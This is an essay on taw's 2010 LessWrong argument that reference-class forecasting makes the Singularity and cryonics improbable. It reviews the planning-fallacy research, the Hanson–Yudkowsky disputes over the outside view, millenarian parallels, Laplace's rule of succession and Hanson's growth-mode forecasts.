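# taw's "Reference class of the unclassreferenceable" and the outside-view case against the Singularity

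## What taw argued, and the forecasting method behind it

*Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* is a short essay that a user called taw posted on the website LessWrong on 8 January 2010. Many of the site's readers believed that machines more intelligent than people would suddenly transform the world, and that people frozen after death might one day live again. taw grouped these beliefs with older promises of new worlds and long life. taw wrote that such promises had always or almost always failed, and that a careful forecaster should therefore give the newer ones a very low probability.

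The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning and its errors, in 2009. Its readers called the expected transformation the Singularity, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. In the comments under the essay, taw described it as the "sudden coming of the new world", whatever the cause. Yudkowsky wrote in a later reply, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, that he usually takes it to mean the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence that would follow once AI systems could improve AI systems. Cryonics is storing people at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

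### The inside view and the outside view

taw took the method from research on why plans overrun. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to a common mistake: people underestimate how long a task will take them even when they know that similar tasks took much longer. Roger Buehler, a social psychologist who studies the mistake, describes the typical case in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. Students admit that they finished past assignments close to the deadline, insist that they will finish the next one well ahead of it, and then finish at the deadline as usual.

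Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to how people forecast. Someone who takes the inside view of a task thinks about its details, such as the steps, the people involved, and the foreseeable obstacles. Someone who takes the outside view sets those details aside and asks how similar tasks turned out. Those tasks are the reference class, and the share of them with a given outcome is the base rate. If 40 of 100 comparable projects collapsed, the base rate of collapse is 40%, and an outside-view forecast for the next project starts from that figure.

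Yudkowsky had summarised the main experiments in an essay called *Planning Fallacy*. In one, Buehler and his colleagues asked a group of people to describe where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. The researchers asked another group only for a date, and its average answer was four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so detailed planning had made the forecasts less accurate. However, neither group had consulted its own record from earlier years, which makes the experiment stronger evidence against detailed scenarios than for reference classes.

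A study of Japanese students comes closer to a test of the outside view. The students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline, so they already had the right forecast but did not use it. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found that this happens partly because people explain their past delays in ways that make them seem irrelevant to the next task. It also found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's.

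The best-known illustration comes from Kahneman's own work. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked each member to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared when they tried to develop a curriculum where none had existed. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also judged Kahneman's team slightly below average in resources. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

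Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo told this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which traced overoptimistic forecasts to the inside view. They wrote that if forecasters apply both methods with equal intelligence and skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield ...". The economist Robin Hanson later passed this claim on to a mailing list in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005). In the McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of the expert's forecast in the curriculum story a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. The case for the outside view had to rest on general grounds, and it required a properly chosen reference class, which would show roughly where the answer lies.

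Choosing a reference class is the least mechanical part of the procedure. Lovallo and Kahneman set out the steps for business planners in a 2003 passage, which the textbook chapter *The outside view* reproduces. Planners pick a class of analogous past initiatives, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and place their own project at a suitable point in that distribution. Lovallo and Kahneman wrote that picking the class "involves both art and science".

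In a comment on taw's essay, a LessWrong user called Roko offered an explanation of why reference class forecasting should work. Cases that share visible features tend to share hidden ones too, and the hidden features determine how the cases turn out. A planner cannot foresee next month's illness or a supplier's bankruptcy, but past projects ran into similar problems, and their records include the resulting delays. On this account, a reference class is useful to the extent that its defining features are linked to the causes of the outcome.

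### The argument of the essay

taw's essay is only a few hundred words long, and it moves fast. Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. In almost every situation, forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases beats forecasting from the particulars. Where precise data let the inside view succeed, the outside view will usually come close to the same answer.
2. Things that promised eternal or very long life form a huge class, and none of them has delivered.
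3. Predictions that rely on technology nowhere near existence have come true very rarely, if ever.
4. Beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, form another huge class, and none of them has come true.
5. Beliefs in almost omnipotent beings, good or evil, have also never come true.
6. Cryonics belongs to the classes in premises 2 and 3, and the Singularity to those in premises 4 and 5. No convincing class exists in which cryonics, the Singularity or superhuman AI does well.
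7. Therefore each of them deserves a very low probability.

taw does not say how low. The essay's target is clearer: fellow readers who considered these things "highly likely or even nearly certain".

The argument depends heavily on premise 6, which taw hardly defends. Any event belongs to many reference classes, so a class with a bad record is weak evidence if an equally apt class has a good one. taw could not think of a class in which cryonics does well, and invited readers to find one for any of the three, but doubted that the attempt would be productive. Several commenters tried, and Yudkowsky dismissed the resulting exchange of rival classes as "Reference Class Tennis".

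Premises 2 to 5 are claims about history, but taw supports them with no list of prophecies, no count, and no named case. Commenters disputed the claimed success rates of zero, some by citing the Industrial Revolution as a new world that did arrive. taw replied that such changes were slow and cumulative, whereas the Singularity is a belief in sudden change. This reply narrows premise 4 to sudden transformations, a restriction that is not in the essay.

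A success rate of zero also means that the merits of a new case can't change the forecast. In Lovallo and Kahneman's procedure, a forecaster can place a project with unusual strengths higher in the range of past outcomes, but if every past case failed, there is no range. One commenter argued that cryonics differs from religious promises of eternal life because the brain is a physical object, often largely intact at death, which future technology might repair. taw replied that these were "fine arguments, but they all take the inside view". That reply is a complete answer within taw's framework, but a reader who doubts the framework will take it as a refusal to consider the arguments.

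taw did give a reason for the refusal. The outside view should be the default, taw wrote in the comments, because a forecast from the inside view comes with no evidence that it is free of systematic bias. taw's example was the fall of the Soviet Union, which many people now describe as bound to happen. According to taw, nobody had predicted it except those who predict such things every year, and the relevant reference classes gave it a low probability, though not zero. Another user objected that everyone he knew in the intelligence services in the late 1980s had given the Soviet Union ten years at most. Hanson asked whether anyone had documented that record, and the user conceded that probably nobody had. The example makes taw's position milder than the string of zeros suggests. taw accepted that highly unusual things happen and denied only that people can reliably pick them out beforehand.

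The essay ends with three ways to resolve the conflict between the record and the readers' confidence. The first, which taw chooses and calls biting the bullet, is to accept the outside view and assign very low probabilities. The second is to find a convincing reference class in which cryonics, the Singularity and superhuman AI are highly probable. The third is to show that there are situations in which the outside view goes badly and consistently wrong and the data are too poor for precise prediction, yet people can somehow predict reliably. taw phrased this last option as a question, and later told Yudkowsky that the essay's questions were what such situations might look like and how anyone would know they were in one.

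The essay drew a lot of comments relative to its score. An archived listing of LessWrong posts shows it with 25 points, the site's tally of votes, and 154 comments. Another user's post from earlier the same day has twice the points and a third of the comments. When one reader asked why so weak an argument had scored so well, another suggested that people enjoyed seeing Yudkowsky's confidence challenged, even though the essay didn't name him. Paul Crowley disagreed with taw but voted for the essay because he found it tightly argued and wanted to hear the counterarguments.

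### Events that supposedly resemble nothing else

The title contains an idea that taw barely argues in the body. An "unclassreferenceable" event would be so unlike anything before it that no reference class fits. But people have described many events that way, so those events form a reference class of their own, and one can ask how often they happened. taw comes closest to this idea in the last of the three ways out. One commenter did not take it from the title, and used the same word to argue that some things fit no useful class, so a forecaster does better to study their details.

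Kahneman and Lovallo's work gives the idea some support. They found that decision makers have "a strong tendency to consider problems as unique", so a feeling that a problem is unique is weak evidence that it is. In their curriculum story, for example, the expert's reference class consisted of teams that were each developing a curriculum where none had existed. Max More (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, similarly argued that the outside view is especially valuable for projects that a company has never attempted. But other companies have usually entered a market that is new to one company, and other teams had written new curricula. These examples do not cover the harder case of an event that is new to everyone.

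Hanson had proposed studying exactly that case more than four years before taw's essay, in an October 2005 discussion on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people who hoped that technology would overcome human limits. He opened the discussion on 11 October by quoting a book review that contained Kahneman and Lovallo's claim for the outside view. He then asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations have taken. taw cites neither Hanson nor the discussion, and nothing in the essay indicates that taw had read it.

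Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view. He wrote that the method needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed. In such data, every case comes from the same process and no case affects another, as with repeated throws of one die. Analogies do not qualify, he argued, because people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be. He concluded that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, and that anyone who attempts a quantitative prediction of the date, whether a confident believer or a sceptic, is "just... plain... screwed".

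Hanson replied that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such condition, and he gave an example of how to forecast without it. A forecaster could collect all the situations in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was similar to it, then count how often the event happened and how long it took. Even with no other information, he argued, this would give a useful estimate of the chance and timing of the next such event. A researcher could then refine the estimate by recording other characteristics of the predictions and using multiple regression, a statistical technique that estimates the contribution of several factors at once. Hanson gave no success rate because nobody had done the study he was proposing, but taw later asserted rates for comparable classes without such a study.

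Yudkowsky (2005) replied on 12 October in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*: "This is exactly what I think you can't do." He thought the curriculum forecast worked because the reference class was obvious. He argued that someone who makes up a class after they already have a question, and perhaps an answer, will let the answer shape it. He thought Hanson had done this, since Hanson must have had a good idea of what he would find in his class. He asked why not use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in "N". There was also no existing list of the class's members, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what counted, and would tend to remember failed or successful predictions depending on their thesis. Yudkowsky declined to say what makes a class obvious, because a list of criteria would give people more points at which to argue for the result they wanted.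 He wrote that a true outside view is fast and takes little effort: one looks up, or asks an expert, what happened the last dozen times someone tried "pretty much the same thing".

Hanson answered the same day by quoting Kahneman and Lovallo, who wrote that people will treat important decisions as unique even when information for an outside view is available, and that adopting the outside view in such cases "violates strong intuitions about the relevance of information". On this reading, the sense that nothing comparable exists is the bias that the outside view is supposed to correct. Hanson added that one can do statistics on any dataset: describe the items, choose a family of models, assign a prior probability, and update it on the data. He granted that leaving out cases because of the conclusion they support may bias the result. But he wrote that the inside view is so often bad that "even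 a crude outside view is ...". His evidence was the record of simple linear models, which add up a few weighted factors and often beat the intuitive judgment of experts.

Hanson's reading of Kahneman and Lovallo is the better one. The curriculum teams were far from identical, and the expert recalled them from memory, much as Yudkowsky feared a compiler would. The evidence from linear models is less relevant here, because researchers need a set of cases with known outcomes to learn that a simple model beats an expert, and Hanson's class of supposedly unique events had no recorded members. Yudkowsky's objection about who decides what belongs in the class therefore stood, at least until someone wrote down a rule for inclusion and applied it without looking at the results. taw's first premise has the same gap. taw conceded that the right class can be hard to find but held that using one is still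 far more reliable than guessing. This is almost exactly Hanson's claim about crude outside views, and taw offered no test of it on events of this kind.

A month later, Hal Finney (2005), another member of the list, recalled the exchange in *The Proactionary Principle* while discussing how to regulate new technology. He wanted to know whether a forecaster should consult the history of "similarly disruptive" technologies, or whether each new one differs too much from its predecessors for their history to be much help. As far as he could tell, the list had not agreed on an answer.

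## Whether a record of failed predictions makes the Singularity improbable

Even if taw picked the right classes, the argument still assumes that no prediction in those classes has ever come true, and that such a record makes the next one very unlikely to come true. Whether the success rate is really zero depends on what one counts.

### What counts as a success

Cyan, a commenter on *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, named a second new world that had already arrived, besides the Industrial Revolution. It came about twenty years before the essay, with the technology that let people argue online. taw replied that such changes were slow, and that the present would look like a new world from 400 years back, but "not that spectacularly different from even 50 years ago". Carl Shulman answered that the Singularity has to be sudden only "relative to timescales of previous changes". By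 that standard industrialisation was sudden too. It took a few generations, and CronoDAS, who mostly sided with taw, thought that little had changed for the average person in the several thousand years between the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

The people who expected a Singularity also disagreed about its speed. DanArmak thought that one spread over 50 years would still qualify, for instance if an AI had to wait for political approval before each change. When another user compared the Singularity to the Industrial Revolution, a visitor called mnuez complained that this was weaselling, and that the word used to mean something at least as drastic as the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution that produced most major groups of animals. Nothing in recorded history remade the whole world within months, so taw's claim of a zero success rate holds up best against mnuez's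 version and is much weaker against a transformation that takes 50 years.

taw's reference class consists of beliefs, so even a sudden new world would not count unless somebody had predicted it. Technologos listed penicillin, vaccines, agriculture, factories and computers as inventions that had lengthened life or changed the human condition. cousin_it objected that taw had asked about predictions, and that it is easy to believe in penicillin after someone has invented it. Technologos then argued that anyone who had predicted that things would stay the same had been wrong. cousin_it replied that doubting the Singularity does not require believing that everything will stay the same, only that this particular change probably won't happen.

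cousin_it had the logic right. If a hundred people each predict a different transformation and one of them happens, a forecast of no change was wrong, yet the hundred prophets still had a success rate of 1%. But the distinction also creates work for taw, who would need a list of predictions, including those that people have forgotten. Cyan held that people with vision had foreseen both new worlds and worked to bring them about, but named none of them. Yudkowsky did give names in the same thread: Nelson and Drexler on the rise of the Internet, and the physicist Leo Szilard on nuclear détente. He thought that they had done better than an outside view would have. Those names show that the rate for big predictions is not exactly zero. They can't show what it is, because Yudkowsky chose them knowing how things had turned out.

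Scoring the list would be difficult too. One commenter objected that eternal life in heaven "isn't a real prediction", because nobody can test whether a dead person has it. If that is right, promises of heaven can't be counted as failures and have to be left out, which removes a large part of taw's class of things that promised eternal life. The alchemists' elixirs stay in, because people could see that the buyers died. Forecasts that have not come due can't be scored either. In January 2010 these included the two best-known dates for the Singularity, 2023 from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and 2045 from the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

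Predictions of doom raise a further problem because many of them are partly right. About six weeks before the essay on the Singularity, taw (2009) claimed in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* that no scientific prophecy of doom had come true, citing Paul Ehrlich on overpopulation and Matt Simmons on peak oil. Stuart Armstrong, a commenter, thought that such forecasts usually combine reasonable science with an unwarranted conclusion. taw judged them only by their conclusions and counted them as failures because the predicted mass suffering and collapse had not happened. Under that rule, taw's list of false alarms could include the AIDS pandemic, which had killed more than 20 million people by then.

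A prediction of disaster can also fail because people acted on it. The sociologist James Hughes describes a possible case in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). In the late 1990s writers warned that old software, which stored years as two digits, would read 2000 as 1900 and shut down power plants and air traffic control. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and replacements, and 1 January 2000 passed quietly. Many analysts believe the spending averted serious failures, although Hughes notes that people still dispute how much of it was necessary. A simple count of failed doomsday predictions would include this one, even though the warning may have prevented the disaster.

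The record is still poor, since predicted transformations that were both sudden and total are at best extremely rare. But the "consistent 0%" in taw's essay is partly a result of how taw scored the cases.

### The likeness to millenarian belief

Hughes's chapter supplies many of the cases that taw left out. He defines millennialism as the expectation that a perfect world will replace the present one after its destruction, and he finds many examples outside Christianity. Chinese rebels followed men who claimed to be Maitreya, the next Buddha, and the Sioux took up the Ghost Dance. In the United States, William Miller derived a timetable for the Second Coming from the Book of Revelation, and several churches descended from his followers survived the failure of the dates they had set. Hughes counts revolutionary socialism and fascism as secular versions. CenSAMM, a research centre that studies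 apocalyptic and millenarian movements, uses the term "technological millenarianism" for the belief that new technology will bring about what believers expected from the return of Jesus.

The Singularity fits the pattern closely enough that people joke about it. In his book, Kurzweil included a picture of himself holding a sign like a street prophet's. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* repeats a critic's phrase for what the book predicted, "the Rapture of the Nerds". Hughes takes the resemblance more seriously. In the roboticist Hans Moravec's writings, he finds an elect who merge with the machines and damnation for people who stay too long on the old Earth.

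The likeness has a less obvious bearing on whether the belief is true. If a longing for a new world produces believers equally often whether or not a new world is coming, their conviction is not evidence either way, and a forecaster should ignore it and rely on the other evidence. The likeness lowers the probability only if the forecaster had been counting the believers' confidence as evidence, or if the longing makes people more likely to believe false claims than true ones. It may well do so for dates. Hughes cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who noticed that most predictions of electronic transcendence fall within the predictor's own expected lifespan. Facts about computers would hardly produce that pattern, so it is a good reason to distrust the dates and a weaker reason to distrust the event.

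Hughes draws no conclusion about whether the Singularity will happen. He writes that his purpose is not to judge the evidence for accelerating change or catastrophic risks, and that he does not regard all such talk as "merely millennialist fantasies". He wants people to check themselves for four distortions: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalism, and the belief that one person or project has a unique role in history. Even these can sometimes be accurate. He says apocalyptic anxiety during the Cuban missile crisis was entirely warranted.

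Others have gone further than Hughes. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, an undergraduate's essay on a forum for effective altruists, grants that AI is a risk but argues that climate scientists deserve more trust, because predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel Christian ones and predictions about the climate do not. Hughes, however, lists climate change among the subjects of apocalyptic concern, and climate science is credible because of its measurements and tested models, even if campaigners use apocalyptic language. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, make a sounder argument. They say that believers in the Singularity rely on faith, because they find neither rational argument nor observation to support the belief. Whether they are right depends on whether such support exists, so the religious parallel adds nothing to their case.

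A person can also see the likeness and still expect a singularity. In 1998 Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea, including one from the novelist David Brin. Brin placed the idea in a long tradition of "techno-transcendentalism", along with Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, space colonies, and nuclear power too cheap to meter. Yet he called a singularity highly likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He meant that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save civilisation. This is a poor reason to expect anything, and the comparison with religion ought to put people on guard against such reasoning. Max More, in the same collection, also saw Christian apocalyptic hopes in the idea, and treated them as a reason to examine it. He argued on economic grounds that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and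 the cooperation of slower organisations, so progress would surge without any sudden break.

### From a run of failures to a probability

Suppose, though, that someone compiled the list, settled the scoring, and found no successes. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. If *s* of *n* past cases succeeded, the probability that the next one will succeed is

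(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession follows if the forecaster, before looking at any cases, treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and if the cases are independent and share the same underlying rate. After 0 successes in 20 cases, the rule gives a probability of 1/22, or 4.5%, that the next case succeeds. After 0 in 100, it gives 1/102, or about 1%.

With no successes on record, the estimated chance of success depends a good deal on the starting assumption. Laplace's assumption amounts to a 50% chance before any data, which is generous for predictions of this kind. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, and it gives about 0.5% after 100 failures. Both estimates are rightly above zero, because even if 3% of such predictions came true in the long run, 100 failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

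taw accepted the general point. AngryParsley had mocked the outside view with the forecast that, since not much changed between 65 million and 50,000 years ago, not much would change afterwards. taw answered that past cases yield chances and not certainties, and that the chance of an event more extreme than any before it depends on the size of the sample: high for a tiny class, low for a huge one. taw then added that the members of a sample are almost never close to independent, and that exact numbers are very hard to work out.

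The failed predictions in taw's "huge" classes may contain far less information than their number suggests, because they may not be independent. Many of the Christian movements in Hughes's chapter took their timetables from the same Book of Revelation, so once one such reading has failed, the failure of the next adds little information. Statisticians approximate the loss with an effective sample size, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between cases. With 100 failed predictions and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective size is about 9, and Laplace's rule then gives the next prediction about a 9% chance of coming true instead of 1%. Nobody has measured the correlation among prophecies, so 9% is only an illustration.

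Hanson similarly argued in the thread that if he gave cryonics a chance of 5% or more, a critic who appealed to the outside view would have to show that similar forecasts came true substantially less often than that (his sentence has the comparison backwards, but the sense is clear). A hundred independent failures would show this, but twenty would not, since they still leave a 4.5% chance of success.

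A forecaster who starts at 1% can also raise that estimate in response to evidence, which someone who starts at zero can never do. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 99, or about 9%. A second, independent piece of equal strength raises the probability to about 50%. To reach 90%, the evidence as a whole would have to be nearly 900 times as likely if the prediction were true as if it were false. The confident readers taw was addressing therefore need very strong evidence to overcome the record of failed predictions, but the record is a much weaker objection to someone who thinks the chance is one in ten.

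The disagreement is then about how strong the evidence from particulars can be, which is where taw's worry about hidden bias matters. If clever believers produce persuasive arguments for false prophecies about as often as for true ones, a persuasive argument barely changes the odds. Ten arguments from the same circle of people also do not count as ten independent pieces of evidence. Evidence that false prophecies usually lack, such as a working prototype, would change the odds. The worry about bias is therefore a reason to judge the arguments strictly, but it does not justify refusing to hear them.

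### Disasters that leave no observers

The record of failed extinction predictions may be misleading, however long it is. A commenter on taw's 2010 essay noted that if one of these predictions had come true, nobody would be here to discuss it. Survivors will always find that every past prediction of extinction failed, whether the danger was small or large. The objection applies only to extinction. People would have been around to notice if a promised paradise had arrived, so failed predictions of utopia still count fully as evidence.

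taw had already met this objection in November 2009, when SilasBarta raised it under *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*. Most prophecies of doom, taw replied, concerned shortages, epidemics, wars and revolutions that would have left plenty of survivors. taw also argued that disasters come in many sizes, and that small ones are far more common than large ones. If nuclear war had a real chance of destroying humanity, there should be limited nuclear wars "with millions dying every couple of years". Survivors can count limited wars, and since 1945 there have been none.

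How well this argument works depends on how much more common limited disasters are than total ones, a ratio taw did not give. Suppose a war that ends humanity has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and limited nuclear wars are a hundred times as common. The world should then have seen about six limited nuclear wars between 1945 and 2009, and their absence would be strong evidence that the assumed risk was too high. If they are only ten times as common, the expected number is 0.6, and it is unsurprising that none occurred. taw's reply therefore works well for dangers such as epidemics, which come in every size, but does little against a danger that is either absent or total. taw allowed for that exception but saw no evidence that most disasters were of that kind.

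Another commenter, timtyler, agreed with taw, saying that civilisation had mostly withstood its wars and pandemics and that this counted against people who predicted much larger ones. SilasBarta argued that there had been lesser disasters, and cited the close calls with nuclear war, the end of the Islamic Golden Age, and the fall of Rome. taw thought that people exaggerate the collapse of Rome, since the eastern half of the empire did well for centuries afterwards. DanArmak answered that the population of the western provinces had fallen by 60 to 80%, and that emigration could not explain the decline. If DanArmak's figures are even roughly right, lesser collapses did happen, and taw's argument is weaker for the slow ruin of a civilisation, though not for nuclear war.

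### Whether the method would rule out every new technology

michaelsullivan thought that taw's way of choosing classes proved too much. For any new technology, he wrote, the class of earlier attempts to do the same thing is either empty or a list of failures. A method that turns such a list into a forecast would have predicted failure for every invention just before it worked, "yet somehow, despite this, new tech happens". Yudkowsky had put the complaint more rudely. He summarised taw's rule as "On average, nothing ever happens for the first time", and asked what it made of the Wright brothers.

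taw did not answer michaelsullivan, but met Yudkowsky's summary with the point about the Soviet Union: unusual events happen, and people just can't reliably pick them out beforehand. This is a coherent position as long as the probability is low and not zero. If one in a hundred proposed marvels works, a forecaster who gives each of them 1% will be well calibrated, and will have given 1% to the aeroplane too. A user called patrissimo defended taw in this spirit, since people who announce amazing things are more often con artists than geniuses.

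Such a forecaster is calibrated but not very useful. Yudkowsky pressed this point by asking whether people in 1900 could really do no better than to expect no flying machine because none had ever flown. CronoDAS asked whether the same reasoning wasn't good enough for rejecting perpetual motion. Another user replied that no one relies on that reasoning, because physics gives independent grounds for thinking perpetual motion impossible. CronoDAS then conceded that flight had obviously been possible, since birds fly, but still would not have believed in the Wrights' aeroplane before they demonstrated it. whpearson drew the same contrast for AI, since nature contains general intelligence but no perpetual motion machine.

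Two projects with identical records of failure can therefore deserve different forecasts, and informed people could sometimes tell them apart in advance. However, a natural example shows only that a thing is possible, not when people will achieve it. Birds had been flying for millions of years before the first powered airplane flew in 1903. michaelsullivan thought that taw had chosen a bad reference class, not that the outside view had failed. In his view, a forecaster of new technology needs a class whose track record separates "feasible attempts" from "utterly foolish ones".

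## How to choose the comparison cases

michaelsullivan did not explain how to find such a class. The difficulty was not new to taw, who had described it in the earlier post on contrarianism about as sharply as any of the later critics.

### One question, several classes

In November 2009 taw tried to apply Hanson's remark that mainstream scientists are usually right and contrarians usually wrong to global warming. If climate research belongs with mainstream science, outsiders should believe it. If it belongs with highly politicised science, taw thought it far more likely to be completely wrong, and if it belongs with scientific prophecies of doom, almost certain to be. taw saw no clear criterion for choosing, and wrote that anyone who thought hard enough could find plausible classes, "each leading to any conclusion you desire". taw allowed an exception only where people agree on the class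 in advance, as they can when forecasting the cost of public works.

A commenter called Bongo illustrated the reference class problem with a bear. A bear is a land mammal, and most land mammals are harmless, but it is also a carnivorous predator, and Bongo supposed that most of those are dangerous. taw replied that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, so the second class is even safer than the first, and that "animals bigger than me" would be a better guide to the danger. People can pick a suitable class for bears because they already know about bears, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about the Singularity.

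Yudkowsky commented on the same post that many disputes between would-be rationalists end in "a game of reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one that favours its own conclusion. He suspected that people form such judgments by intuition and then defend them by pointing to cases that look similar. His own rule was to stop comparing cases and reason about the causes at work in the one in question. CronoDAS objected that this is often too difficult. For example, a bright sixteen-year-old in a classroom cannot check how many protons a gold atom has, and must judge which people to trust.

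The dispute over reference classes resumed as soon as taw published the essay on the Singularity. Yudkowsky put taw's scepticism in the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past", gave that class a success rate of zero, and wrote "PONG". For cryonics, one commenter proposed the class of technologies that bring people back from what doctors would once have considered irreversible death, such as heart transplants and CPR. Roko proposed the class of shocking things that people had said science would never do, such as building flying machines. magfrump liked Roko's class but pointed out a neighbouring class of overly specific things that people later said science would do, such as flying cars and houses on the moon.

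The commenters filled these classes with remembered successes. Nobody listed the failed attempts to revive the dead, so these classes, like taw's, do not give a success rate. Another class proposed for cryonics was too narrow to have a track record. It covered technologies that depend only on recovering biological information from a nearly frozen state and on the fact that fundamental particles of the same kind are interchangeable. When taw asked what else was in the class, the best answer anyone gave was MRI scanners.

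### An outside view that predicts a singularity

Hanson had by then spent more than ten years on an outside view that reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from taw's. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) used estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back to two million BC. He modelled history as a sequence of growth modes. Output doubles at a regular interval within each mode, and occasionally a much faster mode takes over. He also included the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier mode. He later called the changes of mode singularities, a narrower meaning than taw's "sudden coming of the new world".

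| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | 15 years divided by the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 148 times | about 5 weeks |
| Farmers | 860 years | 267 times | about 3 weeks |
| Industry | 15 years | 57 times | about 14 weeks |

If the next transition brings a speed-up like one of these three, an economy that now doubles every 15 years will double every 3 to 14 weeks.

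In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky listed the same doubling times but gave Hanson's forecast as one to two weeks, which does not follow from them. That forecast comes from a second model in Hanson's paper. In the first model, Hanson added exponential curves together and needed an extra stage, with a doubling time of 58 years, to fit the gradual start of industry. That stage splits the last speed-up into two smaller ones, of about 15 times and 4 times. Hanson's projections from the first model therefore ranged from less than three weeks (0.05 years) to 4 years.

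The second model, which Hanson preferred, lets one mode blend slowly into the next, so it does not need the extra stage. It treats the world as still partway through a transition to an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years. The speed-ups are then roughly 150, 250 and 140 times, and the next doubling time is 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate", but it starts from a growth rate of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached. He also tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next hundred years. World product grew 37-fold. The first model predicted 35-fold growth and the second only 22-fold.

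Hanson's popular articles mix the two starting points. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, combines a doubling time of 15 years with speed-ups of 60 to 250 times and arrives at "a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives 3 to 13 weeks, and a starting point of about six years would fit his range better. An earlier essay of his, which Finney (2004) forwarded to extropy-chat, starts from six years and gives seven to sixteen days. The difference hardly matters for the dispute with taw, since an economy that doubled every three months would be a new world by anyone's standard. But it shows how much a numerical outside view can depend on the choice of model.

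The evidence is also thin. There are only three speed-ups, and the first compares brains with human populations, which Hanson admitted are not directly comparable. A growth modeller commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* thought the long-run data so bad that the mathematics might offer no more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate". Hanson himself wrote in *The Great Cycle Rule* that people can't be very sure of such patterns but should not ignore them. When Yudkowsky asked him in 2008 how surprised he would be if the sequence did not continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

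In the 2004 essay, Hanson supplemented the statistics with an explanation, writing that a doubling time of a week or two was hard to take seriously without "at least some account of how it could be possible". He argued that about 70% of world income pays for human labour and the supply of people grows slowly, a limit that machines able to do almost every human task would remove. Finney asked how this fitted with another of Hanson's essays, which had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer. Counting past transitions cannot answer Finney's question, because it is about causes.

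Hanson's forecast conflicted with Yudkowsky's expectation that one AI would improve itself until it far outstripped everyone else. In *Outside View of Singularity*, from June 2008, Hanson argued that the first to adopt each new growth mode had gained less of an advantage than the first to adopt the one before, partly because people had become better at sharing information. He therefore expected "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He also told readers to expect excuses for why the next singularity would be an exception.

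### Where the method stops working

Yudkowsky replied almost at once with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. In it, Plato argues that life must come from death because waking comes from sleeping, and he accuses anyone who points out differences of taking the inside view. Phaecrinon, a fictional character, replies that the right method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate how an entirely new bridge will behave because they understand its parts precisely. Nobody can foresee everything that will delay a textbook, but similar things delay most textbooks, so past cases are the better guide. Neither method may do well when a process is poorly understood and works differently from everything in the proposed class. Phaecrinon says one sign of this is that people cannot agree on which things are similar, such as whether death is like sleep or like a candle burning out.

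Plato has good arguments too. If people may dispute the class, every manager of a late software project will claim that it belongs with the projects that finished on time. Phaecrinon answers that two people who argue about a mechanism are discussing the same thing, and evidence may eventually settle their dispute. Two people with rival "self-evident" classes are stuck. The exchange ends with Plato's reply that people who reason about a mechanism together may only be agreeing on something foolish, and that either of two conflicting outside views might still be more reliable than their conclusion.

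Hanson disliked the parable, but replied that he had never meant that outside views always win, only that people neglect them. He agreed that comparisons get weaker as the cases differ more, but saw no sharp cutoff where they become useless. He wrote that comparing two things requires a useful abstraction that covers both, and that social science has many such abstractions that do not describe a mechanism.

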